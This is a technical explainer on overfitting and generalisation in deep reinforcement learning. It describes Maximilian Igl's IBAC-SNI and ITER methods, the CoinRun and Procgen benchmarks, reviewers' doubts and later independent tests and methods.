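# Shimon Whiteson and Maximilian Igl on generalisation in deep reinforcement learning

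## Overfitting in reinforcement learning and how it is measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, acts in an environment and learns by trial and error to collect more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. This approach has produced strong video game players and controllers for simulated robots, but agents often do well on the game levels they trained on and badly on other levels of the same game. Researchers call this overfitting, because the network has fitted accidents of its training data that do not carry over to new situations.

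Maximilian Igl worked on the problem as a doctoral student at Oxford, advised by Shimon Whiteson. The first half of Igl's thesis, *Inductive Biases and Generalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), covers ways to build extra structure into agents, for environments that hide part of their state and for tasks that share skills. The second half presents two remedies for overfitting. IBAC-SNI controls where random noise enters training, and ITER repeatedly moves what the agent has learned into a new network.

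IBAC-SNI came out of Igl's internship at Microsoft Research in Cambridge. Igl published it in 2019 as *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, with six co-authors from Microsoft (Kamil Ciosek, Yingzhen Li, Sebastian Tschiatschek, Cheng Zhang, Sam Devlin and Katja Hofmann). Whiteson was not an author, but Igl and the co-authors thank him for feedback. Whiteson did co-author the 2020 ITER paper, *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, with Igl, Gregory Farquhar, Jelena Luketina and Wendelin Böhmer. In the thesis, Igl reports having been lead author on both projects and having run most or all of the experiments.

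### How an agent learns

At each time step the agent receives a state from the environment and picks an action. The environment then returns a numerical reward and a new state. This repeats until the episode ends, for instance because the agent has finished a level or died. In CoinRun, a platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, the state is a 64 by 64 pixel colour image, the actions are moves and jumps, and the only reward comes from reaching a coin.

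The policy π(a|s) is the network that turns a state s into a probability for each action a. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every step of delay. CoinRun's designers set γ to 0.999, so a coin 500 steps away counts for about 61% of its full reward. With the more usual 0.99, it would count for less than 1%.

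A single reward at the end of a level gives little hint as to which of several hundred actions earned it. Most current methods therefore train a second estimator, the critic or value function V(s), which predicts the return to expect from a state. Comparing the prediction before a step with the reward and the prediction after it gives the advantage of the action:

$$A_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

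A positive advantage means the step turned out better than the critic predicted, and training makes that action more likely in that state. Practical implementations combine these differences between outcome and prediction over many steps. The critic is also a network in training, so its predictions, and the advantages calculated from them, are poor early on.

Igl tested both remedies on agents trained with Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*.

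1. The current policy, frozen for the moment and called the rollout policy, plays. In the CoinRun experiments it played 256 games in parallel for 256 steps each, which gives 65,536 steps of experience.
2. The critic supplies an advantage estimate for every step.
3. The algorithm goes over this batch several times (three, in CoinRun) and updates the policy and the critic in small steps.
4. It throws the batch away, and the updated policy becomes the next rollout policy.

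A CoinRun agent trained for 256 million steps goes through this cycle about 3,900 times. The data come from the agent's own play, so an agent that dies early in a level collects no data from the later part.

From the second update in a round onwards, the policy under training no longer matches the one that collected the data. PPO corrects for the mismatch with the importance weight, the probability of the recorded action under the new policy divided by its probability under the rollout policy:

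$$c_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi^{r}_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and the superscript r marks the rollout policy. PPO then maximises the average, over the batch, of

$$\min\big(c_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(c_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

where clipping cuts the weight off at the edges of a band around 1. With ε at its usual 0.2, the band runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

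Suppose the rollout policy gave a jump a probability of 0.25 and the updated policy gives it 0.35, so the importance weight is 1.4. If the jump had an advantage of +2, the unclipped term is 2.8 and the clipped term is 2.4. PPO takes the smaller term, which no longer changes with the policy, so this jump gives the update no reason to raise its probability further on the same batch. If the advantage was −2, the terms are −2.8 and −2.4. PPO then takes the unclipped term, so the update can still lower the jump's probability and correct the mistake.

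Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no clipping or other penalty. Researchers later applied the same objective to language models, where *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) aims to improve on it.

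### What a good score can hide

Concern about misleading scores in reinforcement learning predates the field's deep-network era. In *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2011) defined evaluation overfitting as an algorithm doing well in an evaluation but not across the range of conditions the evaluation is meant to represent. Their extreme example uses Mountain Car, a toy problem about getting an underpowered car up a hill. An "algorithm" that starts with the best policy and learns nothing will beat every competitor that learns.

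Real cases are less blatant. A researcher picks a state representation, starting values and a learning rate, runs the simulator, adjusts, and runs it again. Because the simulator can generate unlimited data, the researcher may have built almost everything about the environment into the algorithm by the time of the official test. Whiteson and colleagues stress that this bias is usually unintentional.

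Their remedy was to test on a distribution of environments. A generalised environment is a pair G = ⟨Θ, μ⟩, where Θ is a set of environments and μ gives the probability of drawing each one. In one example, the agent must keep a helicopter hovering near a fixed point, and each trial has a wind it has not encountered before, so tuning the controller to one wind does not help. In the "open" version, the designer may know G and sample from it freely. In the stricter "secret" version, the designer gets only a fixed set of sample environments, and a third party runs the test on others. The same four researchers also argued for such problem generators in *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*.

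As a demonstration, Whiteson and colleagues compared ways of dividing a continuous state, such as position and speed, into cells. One method adapted the cells to the range of values it observed, and another used a fixed range wide enough for every environment. They tuned the methods on 25 environments and tested them on 100 new ones. The adaptive method performed clearly better in all three families of problems, and it roughly matched a "cheater" that was given the correct range in advance. They concede that they designed the distribution of environments to favour adaptation, so the experiment is weak evidence about the adaptive method itself, but it is good evidence that a varied test can reveal a strength that a single environment would hide.

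The 2011 paper only partly anticipates the later findings. It is about learning algorithms that their designers have fitted too closely to one environment, and in its tests the agent learns afresh in each environment. It treats the other kind of overfitting, in which the learned policy fits a sample of data too closely, as "typically not a concern" in reinforcement learning, because a simulator can always supply fresh data. That judgement no longer held once researchers began training large networks on limited sets of levels.

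If the levels never change, a large network can link each familiar image to the button that worked there and score just as well as an agent with a general grasp of gaps and enemies. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels in which each episode began at level one, success led to the next level and failure ended the episode, much as in the Atari games long used as the field's standard test. In most games the agents became competent over the first several levels. When the researchers then chose the sequence at random, they found that the same agents had learned "almost nothing about the underlying level distribution".

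The training score also doesn't help to choose between agents. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals, Munos and Bengio (2018) found agents that all reached the best possible reward in training but differed drastically on tests. They also found that the usual ways of adding randomness did not reliably prevent overfitting or even detect it. On CoinRun, by contrast, Cobbe and colleagues found that making the agent's actions more random improved performance on new levels more than any of the standard techniques they borrowed from supervised learning. The benefit of randomness evidently depends on the environment, and perhaps on where the randomness is added.

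### CoinRun, Procgen and the generalisation gap

CoinRun made overfitting easy to measure. The agent starts at the far left of a level and must get past chasms, fixed obstacles and moving enemies to reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the agent. The episode ends when the agent dies, reaches the coin, or has taken 1,000 steps. A program generates each level from a numeric seed, so researchers can train an agent on a fixed set of levels and then test it, without further learning, on others from the same generator.

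The generalisation gap is the score on the training levels minus the score on the new ones. An agent that scores 90 in training and 70 on new levels has a gap of 20 points. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of different sizes, five times for each size, and obtained these averages with the larger of their two main networks, on a scale that tops out at 100:

| Training levels | Score on training levels | Score on new levels | Gap |
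|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.39 | 66.58 | 32.81 |
| 500 | 99.16 | 80.25 | 18.91 |
| 2,000 | 97.82 | 90.92 | 6.90 |
| 4,000 | 97.70 | 95.87 | 1.83 |
| 16,000 | 98.04 | 97.77 | 0.27 |

The training scores are within two points of each other, but the scores on new levels differ by 31. A ranking based only on training scores would put the agent with 100 levels first.

An agent with a small gap can still score lower on new levels than one with a larger gap. The smaller network, trained on 16,000 levels, had a gap of 1.66 points and scored 87.58 on new levels, while the larger one, trained on 2,000, had a gap of 6.90 and scored 90.92. A user of the agent would care about the score on new levels, and the gap helps to explain that score.

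Procgen, which Cobbe and colleagues released a year after CoinRun, extends the same idea to 16 games, including CoinRun. Agents train on 500 levels of a game, normally for 200 million steps, and are tested on the full range of levels. An easier setting, which needs less compute, uses 200 levels and 25 million steps. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) follows this protocol and calls it standard. The designers chose 500 levels because generalisation starts to appear near that number, but closing the generalisation gap took as many as 10,000.

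Procgen's games use different scoring scales, so the benchmark rescales each score R to (R − R_min)/(R_max − R_min) before averaging. Whiteson and colleagues had warned in 2011 that multiplying one environment's rewards can change which algorithm has the best plain average across environments. To set R_min, the designers trained a policy that could not see the screen. In CoinRun's hard setting, R_min is 5 out of a possible 10, so an agent can get half the available reward without any visual input.

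The 500-level rule resembles the secret test of 2011. Both provide a fixed sample for tuning and use other draws for the test, but under the 500-level rule the training algorithm does the tuning instead of a human designer. Because the generators are public and the rules don't forbid it, a researcher can still adjust a method until it does well on the test levels, which was the original worry.

Some published experiments depart from the standard protocol, which affects how their results should be read. In the IBAC-SNI paper, Igl and colleagues trained agents on the usual 500 CoinRun levels, which mix three grades of difficulty, but tested them only on new levels of the highest grade. The difference between training and test scores therefore reflects the harder test levels as well as the generalisation gap. Comparisons between agents tested on the same levels are unaffected.

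### Multiroom, a test without held-out levels

Generalisation can also raise the training score. In a harder variant of CoinRun with many coins per level, Cobbe and colleagues saw the training score rise from 10.36 with 1,600 levels to 15.15 with 409,600. They suggest that the range of easy and hard levels works as a curriculum, so agents trained on more levels are more likely to learn skills that carry over between training levels.

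Multiroom, the other environment Igl used for both methods, relies on this effect. It is a grid world in which the agent turns, steps forward and opens doors to cross a chain of rooms and reach a green square. Every episode has a new random layout, with one to three rooms in the IBAC-SNI experiments and one to four in the ITER experiments. There are too many layouts to memorise, so an agent makes progress only if what it learns in one helps in others.

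Both papers changed the original game so that the agent sees the whole grid instead of only its immediate surroundings from its own point of view. Igl and colleagues explain in the ITER paper that the original view carries over between layouts by itself. A network that receives the full map has to learn that a door in one corner works like a door in another.

Multiroom has no separate test levels, so researchers cannot measure a generalisation gap on it. Its scores reflect how well and how fast an agent learns, and an agent may learn slowly because it generalises poorly or because it rarely reaches the goal by chance. The Farama Foundation's *Multi Room* page, the environment's official documentation, describes it as "extremely difficult to solve using RL alone" and recommends starting with few rooms and adding more. A better Multiroom score is therefore less direct evidence of generalisation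 than a better score on unseen levels of CoinRun or Procgen.

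## Selective noise and the information bottleneck: IBAC-SNI

Researchers borrowed many of their early remedies for overfitting from supervised learning, where a network learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. Several add random noise to the network. Dropout, one of the most common, switches off each unit in a layer with a fixed probability, such as 0.2, every time the network processes a training example. The pattern of missing units, called the mask, changes on each pass, so a prediction can't depend on one fragile combination of units. After training, all units stay on.

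In supervised learning, noise in the network doesn't change the training examples, but a reinforcement learning agent collects its own examples, so noise that distorts its output can affect them. The noise also distorts the critic and importance weights that the agent uses to learn from those examples. Igl and colleagues designed Selective Noise Injection (SNI) to keep the noise where it regularises and suspend it elsewhere. They also proposed the Information Bottleneck Actor Critic (IBAC), which limits how much the agent's network retains about its input, and combined the two methods as IBAC-SNI.

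### How noise interferes with learning

Noise can make the agent act badly while it collects data. If a mask removes the units that respond to a chasm, the agent may walk into it, and the episode ends before the agent has seen the rest of the level.

Noise also distorts the importance weight. Suppose a jump has probability 0.5 under the mask used during play and 0.8 under the mask used during the update. The weight is then 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, although no parameter has changed. If the jump had a positive advantage, PPO's clipping removes this step from the policy update. If the advantage was negative, the step counts 1.6 times as much as it should.

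Hausknecht and Wagener (2022), in *Consistent Dropout for Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, measured how large such differences are. In an untrained network with four possible actions, two random masks disagreed about the most likely action in 18% of cases at a dropout rate of 0.1, and in 51% at a rate of 0.25. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, PPO with those two rates reached only 61% and 21% of its score without dropout. When Hausknecht and Wagener saved the mask from each step of play and reused it in the update, the figures rose to 95% and 82%. But on the Atari game Breakout, with half the units off, PPO did better without this fix. These are all training scores, so they don't show whether dropout improves play on new levels.

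Noise in the critic remains a problem because it can shift both of the predictions used to compute an advantage. If a step earns no reward and changes nothing important, its true advantage is about zero. But if noise shifts each prediction by up to 0.4, the estimated advantage can be anywhere from −0.8 to +0.8, and the update will encourage or discourage the action for no good reason. Noise also harms the critic's training, because the critic's targets include its own predictions for later states.

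### Selective Noise Injection

SNI needs a way to suspend the noise. For dropout, Igl and colleagues draw one mask and keep it fixed for a whole round of play and updates, which worked better in their tests than turning dropout off. A round of training runs as follows, where a bar marks a network whose noise is suspended.

1. The noise-free rollout policy π̄ʳ plays and collects a batch of experience.
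2. The noise-free critic V̄ supplies the advantages and the targets for its own training.
3. The algorithm computes the policy gradient (the direction in which to change the parameters) twice on the same batch, once with the noise-free policy π̄ and once with the noisy policy π.
4. It adds the two gradients with weights λ and 1 − λ.

If G(rollout policy, updated policy, critic) stands for the gradient, the rule is

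$$G^{\text{SNI}} = \lambda\, G(\bar\pi^{r}, \bar\pi, \bar V) + (1-\lambda)\, G(\bar\pi^{r}, \pi, \bar V)$$

In the example of the jump, the noise-free gradient now compares 0.5 with 0.5, so the importance weight is 1 until the parameters change. The noisy gradient may still compare 0.5 with 0.8. SNI therefore removes all the noise from the critic and the rollouts but only some of it from the importance weights, and λ sets how much. Igl and colleagues expect the noise-free gradient to matter most early in training, before the network has learned to compensate for the noise. They tested λ = 1, which drops the noisy gradient, and λ = 0.5.

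### The information bottleneck

IBAC splits the policy network in two. An encoder turns the state s into an internal code z, and a decoder turns the code into action probabilities. For each number in the code, the encoder produces a mean and a spread, and the network draws the number at random from the corresponding Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The bottleneck loss is

$$L_{\text{IB}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log q_\theta(a \mid z) + \beta\, D_{KL}\big(p_\theta(z \mid s)\,\|\,q(z)\big)\big]$$

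where p is the encoder, q(a|z) the decoder, and q(z) a fixed Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first term favours codes from which the decoder can pick good actions. The second is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the code's distribution for this state lies from the fixed one.

This loss comes from supervised learning, where every input comes with a correct answer. To apply it to reinforcement learning, Igl and colleagues treat the agent's state–action pairs as the data and weight each pair by its advantage. The analogy is loose because advantages, unlike probabilities, can be negative, but the gradient of the first term is the ordinary policy gradient with the code inserted.

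For a single number in the code, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the penalty is

$$D_{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

If the encoder gives μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every state, the penalty is zero and the number carries no information, because its distribution is the same whatever is on the screen. If the encoder instead gives μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 whenever an enemy is close, the decoder can usually recognise such states, but the penalty for them is ½(4 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.39), or about 2.32. With β at 0.0001, the value Igl and colleagues used on CoinRun, this adds 0.00023 to the loss. Training tends to keep the distinction if it improves the choice of actions enough to outweigh that addition, and to erase it otherwise.

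The full IBAC loss adds the usual parts of an actor-critic algorithm:

$$L^{\text{IBAC}} = L^{\text{IB}}_{\text{AC}} + \lambda_V L^{V}_{\text{AC}} - \lambda_H H^{\text{IB}} + \beta L^{\text{KL}}$$

These are the policy loss computed through the code, the critic's prediction error, a bonus for keeping the actions varied, and the KL penalty. (The weights λ_V and λ_H are unrelated to SNI's λ.) The critic also uses the compressed code. The bonus counts only the randomness in the decoder's choice of action, because under SNI the agent acts with each code fixed at its mean, so randomness in the code would not help exploration.

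With λ = 1, the code is always set to its mean, so its spread never affects an action. The KL penalty then reduces to a penalty on large activations, much like weight decay applied to the code instead of the parameters. The bottleneck therefore limits information only because of the noisy gradient.

Compression should help most when data are scarce. Early in training, the agent has seen little beyond the first stretch of each level, and a background colour may by chance accompany the states in which jumping led to reward. The critic is also still inaccurate, so the advantage estimates are unreliable. A network with no limit on the information in its code can store many such coincidences. Igl and colleagues cite theoretical work in which the best worst-case guarantee requires more compressed features when there are fewer examples. They acknowledge that this guarantee no longer holds once the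 agent reaches new kinds of states, but think it reasonable to assume that the benefit carries over when all the states share something stable, such as the laws of physics.

### The 2019 experiments

Igl and colleagues first tested the bottleneck on a classification task, without an agent. The task had five classes, and each example was a string of 100 numbers containing two clues to its class. One clue was a noisy pattern across the whole string. The other was a pattern of 20 numbers pasted over part of the first, and only this shorter pattern carried over to the test set. They could make the long clue more or less general by varying how many different long patterns stood for the same class.

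Every network fitted the training data perfectly, so the test error measured how far each had relied on the clue that carried over to the test data. Most regularisation techniques performed about equally, but the bottleneck did better, both with few training examples and when the two clues differed only slightly in generality. This supports the argument about scarce data, although the learner in this experiment had no influence on the data it received.

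Igl and colleagues trained each kind of agent 30 times in the grid world Multiroom. IBAC-SNI solved 43% of the two-room layouts and 21% of the three-room layouts, while the other fully trained agents solved under 3% and none, respectively. In single rooms, SNI slightly lowered the score, which they attributed to less random behaviour. Randomness seems to help an agent find a nearby goal by chance but hinder it on a longer route.

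The CoinRun experiment used the usual 500 training levels and only three runs per method. All agents used weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, and data augmentation, which here covered random rectangles of the image with random colours. Adding dropout lowered the score on new levels, with or without SNI. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales activations using the average and spread of the current batch, lowered it most, although the best agent of CoinRun's designers had used that combination. Only IBAC-SNI clearly beat weight decay and data augmentation alone, and it did better with λ = 0.5 than with λ = 1.

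Igl and colleagues also tracked the KL divergence between the rollout policy and the policy being updated, as a proxy for the variance of the importance weights. The divergence was lower without noise. With noise, it was much higher for dropout than for IBAC. This fits the finding that dropout learned fastest with λ = 1, while IBAC could benefit from the noisy gradient.

The results in the appendix limit how much can be attributed to the bottleneck itself. Without weight decay and augmentation, IBAC learned faster than the other methods, but its score on new levels fell as training went on, the usual sign of overfitting. Igl and colleagues suggest that IBAC finds more general features early but still overfits later without other regularisation.

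Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, audited the released code of twelve projects and found that IBAC-SNI's test scores are running averages over recent games, played while training continued. Each average therefore covers several successive versions of the policy rather than one finished agent. The training scores come from a matching procedure, so the comparison between the two is fair, and Keshari does not claim that any published number is wrong.

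### What the reviewers doubted

The three NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Igl and colleagues found the problem well motivated, but two had reservations about the evidence. One considered standard errors "somewhat meaningless" with only five runs. Another called SNI an "ad-hoc mixture of training modes" and asked for comparisons with other ways of mixing, such as changing the dropout rate on a schedule. This reviewer also did not see how the formula prevented the harms that motivated it, and pointed out that the method meant to reduce variance had the highest variance in Multiroom. The reviewer raised the score after the authors replied.

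The published paper addresses some of these criticisms. Its 30 runs on Multiroom answer the complaint about sample size there, but CoinRun still has only three. The comparison of λ = 0.5 with λ = 1 shows that both gradients contribute to IBAC's result, though the paper reports no other way of mixing them. Igl and colleagues measured only one of the proposed harms, the distortion of the importance weights. They didn't count the episodes that noise had cut short or measure the noise in the critic, so we can't tell from the experiments how much each repair contributes.

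### A test on sixteen games

Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) reported a larger independent test in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, running IBAC-SNI ten times on each of the 16 Procgen games. They used the original code with the settings that had worked best on CoinRun. The other conditions differed. They used Procgen's easier setting, with 200 training levels, and tested on the full range of levels instead of the hardest grade. IBAC-SNI kept its weight decay and augmentation but was compared with plain PPO.

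On new levels IBAC-SNI averaged 102.9% of PPO's score, which looks like a draw. The median game was at 86.2%, and the scores for single games are stranger than either figure suggests:

| Game | PPO, training levels | PPO, new levels | IBAC-SNI, training levels | IBAC-SNI, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 8.9 | 4.0 | 19.1 | 0.8 |
| StarPilot | 29.8 | 24.7 | 26.7 | 4.9 |
| BossFight | 8.5 | 7.7 | 7.9 | 1.0 |
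| CoinRun | 9.3 | 8.5 | 9.6 | 8.7 |
| Ninja | 7.4 | 5.9 | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| Maze | 9.1 | 5.7 | 8.2 | 10.0 |
| Heist | 7.1 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 9.8 |

IBAC-SNI has 408% of PPO's score on Heist, and without that game its average falls to about 83% across the other 15. (This calculation takes PPO's Dodgeball score as 1.7, because the 11.7 printed in the paper doesn't fit the paper's own average.) The 408% is also relative to a very low PPO score. Keshari found that an agent pressing buttons at random scores 3.15 on new Heist levels, more than the 2.4 that Raileanu and colleagues report for PPO.

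The Heist result is hard to accept. The game pays either 0 or 10, so the scores imply that IBAC-SNI finished about 48% of the levels it had trained on and 98% of levels it had never seen. Both sets come from the same generator, and PPO scores higher on the training levels. IBAC-SNI beat PPO on six games. It won CoinRun by 0.2 points, and on the other five (Heist, Maze, Ninja, Leaper and CaveFlyer) it scored higher on new levels than on training levels. Better generalisation could bring the two scores together, but it would not normally put the new levels so far ahead. An error in testing or recording seems at least as likely.

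The losses are also large. On BigFish, IBAC-SNI more than doubled PPO's training score but almost completely failed on new levels. Settings tuned on CoinRun may not suit the other games, and Raileanu and colleagues didn't report retuning them. Still, someone using the method as published would have had no reason to expect a gain across Procgen.

### Later methods

In a follow-up, Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, put several methods on the same scale:

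| Method | What it changes | Mean score on new levels (PPO = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| IBAC-SNI | Limits noise and information in the network | 102.9 |
| Mixreg | Trains on blends of two images | 114.6 |
| PLR | Replays the levels with most left to learn | 128.3 |
| UCB-DrAC | Trains for the same output on altered images | 139.7 |
| PPG | Trains policy and critic in separate phases | 152.2 |
| IDAAC | Gives policy and critic separate networks | 163.7 |

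UCB-DrAC, the method of Raileanu and colleagues, addresses a problem similar to the one behind SNI. If an agent plays from the original image but the update uses a cropped or recoloured one, the importance weight compares probabilities for two different inputs and can be far from 1 before any learning. UCB-DrAC computes the weight from the original images only, and adds a separate penalty for differences between the network's outputs for the original and altered images. Its median is 118.5%, so its lead over IBAC-SNI doesn't depend on a few extreme games.

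The problem IDAAC addresses may also explain some of IBAC's trouble. Raileanu and Fergus compare two Ninja levels that start with equivalent scenes but take a PPO agent 24 and 50 steps to finish. The right first move is the same in both, but discounting makes the expected returns differ, so a critic can predict them only from level-specific details such as the background. When the policy and critic share a network, the policy can use those details too. IBAC's policy and critic use the same code, so training the critic favours keeping level-specific details in it, while the KL penalty favours removing them.

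In *Mode-Dependent Rectification for Stable PPO Training*, Mohamad, Ponzio and Descombes (2026) trace sudden collapses in PPO with batch normalisation to a mismatch between the network that acts and the network being updated. Igl and colleagues had identified the same mismatch in 2019, but measured it only for dropout and IBAC. The 2026 remedy is similar to SNI, but SNI mixes noisy and noise-free gradients in each update, while the newer method runs several updates with the noise on and then a second set with it off, just before the agent acts again. Mohamad and colleagues report that this restored stable training with batch normalisation and also stabilised dropout.

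In *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026) argue that any method that removes information may discard the wrong things on new levels, because the part of the network that decides what to discard has itself learned from the training levels. This objection applies to IBAC's encoder, since the KL penalty does not control how it handles unfamiliar images. Horsch and colleagues instead let the network decide separately, for each pair of image regions, whether one may influence the other, and train it to keep only about 5% of the possible paths from input to output. Each early decision then depends on two regions rather than the whole screen. On Procgen, this outperformed PPO and a method that masks the image directly, with a large gain on Dodgeball.

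*Representation Convergence* (2025) argues for using mutual distillation to keep a policy from fitting irrelevant features. In mutual distillation, networks learn to reproduce one another's outputs. Igl and Whiteson had already used distillation in 2020, when they added ITER to IBAC-SNI.

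## Changing training data and repeated relearning: ITER

IBAC-SNI limits what a network stores and where noise affects it. ITER addresses a different problem, the order in which the network receives its data. An agent's early experience differs from its later experience even in a game whose rules never change, and a single network normally trains on all of it.

In *The Impact of Non-stationarity on Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an early version of the ITER paper, Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) identify three sources of this change. First, the agent visits different states as its policy improves. A random policy rarely gets past the start of a level, while a better one reaches the later parts. Second, the true values of states change because they depend on what the agent does next. If a CoinRun agent usually dies at the second chasm, the opening of the level has a low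 value, but the same image has a high value once the agent can clear the chasm. Third, the critic learns from bootstrapped targets, which combine the reward with the critic's own prediction for the next state. Even under a fixed policy, each revision of that prediction changes the target for the state before it.

This non-stationarity is transient, fading as the policy settles. Igl and colleagues suspected that a network forgets less of what it learned from outdated data than researchers commonly expect, and that what remains harms generalisation.

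### Altered data in image classification

In reinforcement learning, changing the training data also changes how the agent explores, so it is hard to tell what caused a result. Igl and colleagues therefore first tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained networks for 2,500 epochs (passes through the training data), altering the data for the first 1,000 and using the full, clean set for the last 1,500.

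In one version, the dataset started small and grew after every epoch, just as an agent reaches more states as it improves. In another, all the labels were wrong at first and the experimenters corrected a fixed number after each epoch, to imitate a critic with a consistent bias that shrinks over time. The noisy-label version used the same schedule, but the incorrect labels were redrawn every epoch, so the errors fluctuated.

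| Data in the first 1,000 epochs | Final training error (%) | Final test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.17 ± 0.09 | 14.8 ± 0.70 |
| Noisy labels | 0.19 ± 0.09 | 16.8 ± 0.70 |
| Wrong labels | 0.20 ± 0.08 | 19.2 ± 0.43 |
| Growing dataset | 0.18 ± 0.08 | 23.4 ± 0.83 |

The growing dataset never contained a wrong label, yet it led to 58% more test errors than clean data. Test accuracy had levelled off by the end, so more clean training would probably not have closed the gap. Igl and colleagues suggest that the growing dataset harmed generalisation most because it had the least variety of images early on, and that noisy labels harmed it least because noise can also regularise.

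The comparison with reinforcement learning is loose, as Igl acknowledges in the thesis. The experiment shows that early data can do lasting harm that doesn't show up in the training score, but it can't measure how much of an agent's generalisation gap comes from this effect.

### Legacy features

Suppose a network first trains on a few hundred photographs in which most aeroplanes appear against blue sky. A feature that detects blue will help it label aeroplanes. When the full dataset arrives, the feature still works for many images, so training does little to replace it with one that detects wings. The network can memorise the exceptions using additional features, so its training error falls almost to zero, but it still relies partly on blue when labelling new images.

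Igl and colleagues call such leftovers legacy features. Their hypothesis implies that early features do the most harm when they are useful but flawed. Useless features give the network nothing to reuse, so training can overwrite them.

To test this, they trained networks for 700 epochs on data with a fixed degree of alteration, then for 800 epochs on the clean set. Between phases, they measured how useful the features learned so far were by freezing everything except the last layer, training a new last layer on clean data, and recording its test accuracy. Networks whose first-phase features supported only about 30% accuracy ended up nearly as good as those trained on clean data throughout. When those features supported around 60%, final accuracy dipped clearly. The dip was small for noisy labels and substantial for the other two alterations. The worst results came from starting with half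 the labels correct or with only 2% of the images (1,000 photographs).

Igl and colleagues also used these results to rule out lost flexibility as the main cause. Early training might leave a network less able to learn, for instance if some of its units go "dead" and output zero whatever the input. If this were the main cause, the networks with the most badly altered early data should have finished worst, but they finished comparatively well. The argument is convincing for these networks, though an agent that trains for hundreds of millions of frames might still lose flexibility.

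They also predicted that a network with flawed early features would need more features in total. When they decomposed the networks' internal representations of 10,000 test images into independent directions, the networks in the dip did spread their activity over more directions.

Igl and colleagues got the idea for the remedy from another experiment, in which they trained freshly initialised networks (students) to copy the damaged networks' (teachers') predictions on the training images, without using the true labels. The students reached the same test accuracy as a network trained on clean data from the start. This is unsurprising if the teachers labelled nearly all the training images correctly, as the fully trained networks did, because the students were then learning from almost clean labels. But it does show that a teacher's outputs can be good training material even when its internal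 features are poor.

### The ITER loop

A reinforcement learning agent can't simply start from scratch on its latest data, because current algorithms need data close to what the policy being trained would collect. ITER avoids this problem by using a teacher that supplies an answer for every state in the data.

1. PPO trains a policy and a critic for an initial period.
2. The algorithm creates a student policy and critic with random parameters. The current agent becomes the teacher.
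3. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs on states from the teacher's own play.
4. The student replaces the teacher, PPO training continues, and the process returns to step 2.

Copying the teacher's parameters would reproduce its behaviour exactly but also carry over the legacy features. A fresh student instead learns its own features from data that change much less.

The student minimises a loss with four parts:

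$$L = \alpha_\pi L_\pi + \alpha_V L_V + L_{PG} + \lambda_{TD} L_{TD}$$

The first two parts do the distilling. With k for the teacher and k + 1 for the student, they are

$$L_\pi = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(\pi^{(k)} \,\|\, \pi^{(k+1)})\big], \qquad L_V = \mathbb{E}\big[(V^{(k)} - V^{(k+1)})^2\big]$$

averaged over the states the teacher visits. If the teacher gives a jump a probability of 0.8 and a step to the right 0.2, while the new student gives each 0.5, the policy loss is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. The student gets a target for every action in the state, whereas PPO learns only from the uncertain outcome of the action the agent took. Distillation therefore needs much less data than training a similar policy with PPO.

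The other two parts are PPO's standard losses for the policy and the critic, computed on the teacher's data with importance weights to correct for the difference between student and teacher. The student never matches its teacher perfectly, and without these terms performance could drop when it replaces the teacher. The weights on the imitation losses, α_π and α_V, start at 1 and 0.5 and fall to zero during each distillation, so the student gradually shifts from imitation to pursuing reward. The student's critic also bootstraps from its own predictions, which brings back one of the three sources of non-stationarity, so ITER reduces the problem but does not remove it.

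There are two ways to supply the data. In sequential distillation, the algorithm stores the teacher's most recent experience and trains the student on that fixed set. The data are stationary, but they take up memory, and some come from situations the current teacher no longer encounters. The experimenter also has to choose how much to store, since a small set makes overfitting more likely and a large one contains more outdated data. In parallel distillation, the student trains on each new batch alongside the teacher. The teacher keeps changing, though far less than a policy learning from scratch. The two versions performed about equally well, and Igl and colleagues used the parallel one for their main experiments.

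On Procgen, three graphics processors (GPUs) trained each agent and a fourth tested it continuously. Each training GPU processed 250 million frames. The initial PPO phase took 50 million frames and each distillation took 70 million, so the first student took over at 120 million and the second at 190 million. The second student then trained with PPO for the remaining 60 million frames, which were too few to distil a third.

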